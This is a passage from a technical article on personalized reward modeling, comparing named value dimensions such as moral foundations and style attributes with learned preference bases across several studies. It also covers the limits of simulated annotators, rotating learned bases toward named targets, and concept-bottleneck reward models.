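That condition fails if the named dimensions are redundant. *EXACT* (2026) personalizes responses using attributes ranging from "Formal" and "Concise" to "Utilitarian" and "Collectivist", and notes that formal responses are often also respectful. If the scores for formality and respectfulness were always equal, weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) on them would all give the same rewards. Nearly redundant dimensions also require more comparisons. By the usual regression formula, which is only a rough guide here, estimating the weights equally precisely takes about ten times as many comparisons when two scores have a correlation of 0.95 as when they are uncorrelated.

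Even without redundancy, the size of a user's weights can reflect how consistently they choose rather than how much they care. Doubling all the weights leaves every ranking unchanged and only increases the predicted consistency of the user's choices. A user with weights (2, 1) may therefore choose more consistently than one with (1, 0.5), without caring more about anything. The ratios between one person's weights are a better guide to their priorities, though they also depend on the rating scales.

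### Six moral foundations and three centuries

The general method in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, by Rachel Freedman, learns the bases from people's choices, as LoRe does. Freedman calls the learned bases "not inherently interpretable", although she expects a small number of them to capture shared axes of disagreement. Her proof of concept skips the learning step and sets V to the identity matrix, so the six bases are the six foundations of the MFQ-2.

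The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote all 78 responses. Of these, 48 answer six calibration questions on subjects such as blasphemy, divorce and redistributing wealth. The other 30 answer three demonstration questions about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman defined the foundations for the model and asked for answers that upheld or rejected them without naming them. For the demonstration questions, Freedman also specified how strongly each answer should support or oppose each foundation.

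Two fresh instances of the same model, which were not shown those targets, then rated the shuffled responses from −2 (strongly against a foundation) to +2 (strongly for it). Their ratings correlated at 0.97, and Freedman averaged them to get the scores φ.

The annotators were simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Freedman hand-picked the average weights for two groups in each century, then sampled each individual's weights around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.3.

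| Century and group | Share | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th, traditionalist | 75% | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 16th, reformist | 25% | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 20th, traditionalist | 50% | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 20th, liberal | 50% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 21st, progressive | 70% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
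| 21st, conservative | 30% | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Each annotator made 20 choices between calibration responses, with the random errors that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Freedman then estimated the six weights from those choices. The estimated rewards ordered pairs of demonstration responses the same way as the true rewards in 91% of cases for the sixteenth century, 86% for the twentieth and 90% for the twenty-first.

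The twentieth-century figure is the most impressive because those jurors' rankings have an average correlation of less than 0.1, so the fit must have picked up differences between individuals. Sixteenth-century jurors mostly agree with one another, so giving them all the same average weights would probably also have done well. Twenty choices can evidently be enough to estimate six weights if the axes are known and people choose exactly as the model assumes.

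The experiment provides no evidence that learning from real choices would find the moral foundations. Freedman put them into the instructions for the responses, the ratings and the annotators' weights, and the fit included no other axes.

The later votes depend on the same choices. Juries of 30 simulated annotators picked one of ten answers to each demonstration question. On women's rights, the sixteenth-century juries always chose the answer that heaven set man over woman, whose scores are (0, −2, 1, 1, 2, 1) in the order of the table. The average sixteenth-century traditionalist gives it a reward of 7.2, and the average twenty-first-century progressive gives it −3.6. The twenty-first-century juries most often chose a demand for the same rights without conditions, which gets −4.0 from the traditionalist and 5.1 from the progressive. Freedman says that the winner in a homogeneous group "largely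 follows by construction".

### What a fixed list can't represent

Under all four voting rules that Freedman tried, the twentieth-century juries most often chose yes when asked whether the state should put people accused of witchcraft on trial and punish them. Real people in the twentieth century would mostly have said no, because they didn't believe in witches. None of the six dimensions represents that belief, so no choice of weights could express it directly, though the hand-picked weights may also be at fault. The winning answer scores well on purity, authority, loyalty and proportionality, and even on care because it promises relief to the "afflicted girls", so a simulated traditionalist likes it.

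When the annotators are real, a fit can also push preferences outside the list into the nearest named dimension. Suppose the list includes tradition but not formality, and each extra point of tradition in a response comes with half a point of formality on average. If a user's true weights are w on tradition and v on formality, the fitted weight on tradition will be roughly

w + 0.5v

A user who doesn't care about tradition but has a weight of 2 on formality therefore gets a weight of 1 on tradition. More choices of the same kind would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. Naming the bases determines what each score means, but a user's weight on a base can still fail to measure how much they care about it. Adding formality to the list would solve this case, as long as some responses are formal but not traditional, or traditional but not formal.

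The scores also depend on who does the rating. In Freedman's target profiles for women's rights, three answers were nearly identical, and each was meant to score +1 on loyalty. The raters gave one of them +1 and the other two 0, and scored all three the same on everything else. The answer rated +1 won every sixteenth-century vote. Any juror with a positive fitted weight on loyalty had to rank it above the other two, so a one-point difference in the loyalty rating decided which of the three won.

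High agreement between the raters doesn't rule out this kind of error, because both were copies of the model that had written the answers and could share its mistakes. Freedman doesn't compare their ratings with human ones. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, a language model's value ratings agreed only moderately with those of human readers.

### How much accuracy do the names cost?

Named dimensions can predict choices better than an unrestricted model when there is little data per user. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a short questionnaire with several possible responses to each question and asked it to name 20 features on which the responses differed. GPT-4o didn't see anyone's choices. A smaller language model scored every response on each feature, and the researchers fitted 20 weights per user. For comparison, they trained a separate reward model for each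 user.

Both methods were tested on two datasets. In DnD, ten fantasy characters each choose one of three actions in 129 situations, and in ELIP, eight users each choose one of four answers to 100 questions. The table gives the percentage of unseen choices each method predicted correctly. The small language model in the second column either scored the features or was the starting point for the separate reward models.

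| Data | Small language model | 20 named features | Separate reward model per user | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | Phi-4-Mini | 69.4 | 63.9 | 33.3 |
| DnD | Llama-3.2-3B | 63.9 | 62.6 | 33.3 |
| ELIP | Phi-4-Mini | 75.3 | 72.0 | 25.0 |
| ELIP | Llama-3.2-3B | 71.0 | 70.9 | 25.0 |

The separate reward models largely memorized their training data, matching at least 96% of the choices in it. The named features avoided this partly because there were only 20 numbers to fit. But bases shared between users, as in LoRe or PReF, have the same advantage, and Thonet and colleagues don't compare their method with either. No published study seems to have compared named and learned bases on the same real users, so we don't know which would predict better.

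The datasets also favour named bases. GPT-4o wrote the responses, proposed the features and made the users' choices. The ELIP users differ only in how expert, detailed and humorous they want answers to be, so a list of 20 features would almost certainly cover their preferences.

Changing the scoring model mattered as much as changing the method. Replacing Phi-4-Mini with Llama-3.2-3B cost the same named features 5.5 points on DnD and 4.3 on ELIP, which removed most of their lead. Thonet and colleagues' method averages the possible scores, weighted by their probability. They also tried an earlier method that takes a single score from the text the model generates, and with Llama-3.2-3B and the same features, it reached only 60.6% on ELIP.

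Research with real votes suggests that named values slightly improve predictions of what people prefer. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) predicted which of two comments got more net votes in each of 45 Reddit communities. It trained small networks to detect 19 attributes (the ten Schwartz values and nine aspects of style, such as humour and politeness), then added the networks' internal activations to an ordinary encoding of the text, whose dimensions have no names.

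Average accuracy was 83.7% without attributes, 84.4% with the Schwartz values, 84.5% with the style attributes and 84.9% with all 19, so the unnamed encoding accounted for nearly all of the accuracy. Adding only the attribute scores raised accuracy to 84.0%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the activations, which may contain more than the attributes they are named after. Li and colleagues acknowledge that preferences also depend on qualities outside their list, such as technical accuracy. Their results concern communities, so they don't show whether individual users differ along the Schwartz values.

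A short list may still cover much of what annotators have in common. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that between five and ten concepts account for much of the preference signal in each of six widely used datasets. One of its example concepts, a response with several paragraphs and headings, concerns formatting.

### Rotating learned bases toward names

Instead of replacing the learned bases, researchers could use the freedom to re-mix them. They would rate a sample of responses on K named targets and look for the re-mixing that brings the K basis scores as close as possible to those ratings. If S is the table of basis scores and T the table of ratings, with a row for each response, the least-squares solution is

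R = (SᵀS)⁻¹ SᵀT

If R is invertible, re-mixing the bases in this way doesn't change any prediction. For example, if the bases are "care plus authority" and "care minus authority", half the sum of their scores is the care score and half the difference is the authority score. User A's weights of (1.5, 0.5) on these bases convert back to (2, 1) on care and authority.

Factor analysts call this target rotation, or Procrustes rotation when they want to emphasize the danger, after the figure in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit a bed. The danger is that the formula returns a best match whether or not the bases have anything to do with the targets. As when predicting questionnaire scores from user weights, part of the match will be luck, so researchers should check it on responses they didn't use to find R. If the match is poor, the target probably lies outside the span of the bases,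 in which case no rotation can reproduce it.

### Keeping some bases unnamed

Another option is to name what one can and learn the rest:

r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y)ᵀ w_u + e(x, y)ᵀ V a_u

Here V contains only the unnamed bases, and a_u holds the user's weights on them. These bases can capture preferences that the list omits, but they also bring back some of the earlier ambiguity in the weights. If the embedding contains enough information to reproduce the care score, an unnamed basis can duplicate that score. A user's weight on care can then shift between the named and unnamed bases without changing the predictions.

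Requiring the unnamed scores to be uncorrelated with the named ones prevents this, but it also attributes everything the two share to the named scores. In the earlier example, the unnamed basis would represent only the part of formality that is uncorrelated with tradition. The user who likes formality would get accurate predictions but still have a weight of 1 on tradition.

### Concept bottlenecks

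A concept-bottleneck reward model learns to produce the named scores itself. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict scores for ten concepts, including honesty, safety and verbosity, from a frozen embedding. The reward is a weighted sum of those ten scores. The weights depend on the prompt but not on the user. If they depended on both, the model could represent people who apply a value to some requests and not to others.

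GPT-4o supplied the training labels by judging which of two responses was better on each concept. Labelling every pair on every concept is expensive, so Laguna and colleagues tested ways of choosing which labels to request. Requesting the labels expected to most reduce the model's uncertainty improved its concept predictions faster than requesting labels at random, but accuracy on preferences was similar. The researchers had constructed those preferences as a linear combination of the same ten concepts, so no preference could depend on anything else. The experiment therefore can't show how much accuracy a bottleneck would lose with real people.

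Concept bottlenecks can also leak. Because the network learns to predict concepts and preferences at the same time, its "verbosity" score may pick up other information that helps predict choices. The network then predicts choices more accurately, but the score becomes a worse measure of verbosity. Fixed scores like those in FaST can't change this way, so checking concept predictions against labels on new responses is more important for concept bottlenecks.

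### Making learned parts easier to name

Researchers can also name the bases after training, and design the training to make them easier to name. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, do this with a model that has several reward functions, called experts, and a router that weights them according to the prompt. They add penalties that make the router use few experts for any one prompt but all of them about equally overall, and that keep the experts' scores uncorrelated.

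Five experts were trained on choices from Reddit forums grouped into four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. The model wasn't given the categories. With the penalties, 84.8% of the prompts that most strongly activated an expert came from that expert's main category, compared with 60.8% without them. The penalties also lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 70.2%, slightly below the 70.7% of a single shared reward.

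However, the clearer experts were easier to recombine. After 50 examples of a new preference from the RPR benchmark, the model with penalties gained 25.8 percentage points and the one without gained 9.6. A lower starting accuracy could account for part of that difference, but the result is still a good reason not to treat interpretability as only a drawback. Wang and colleagues name their experts after the prompts that activate them, though, so a label like "cooking" describes where an expert is used without identifying what it rewards in an answer.
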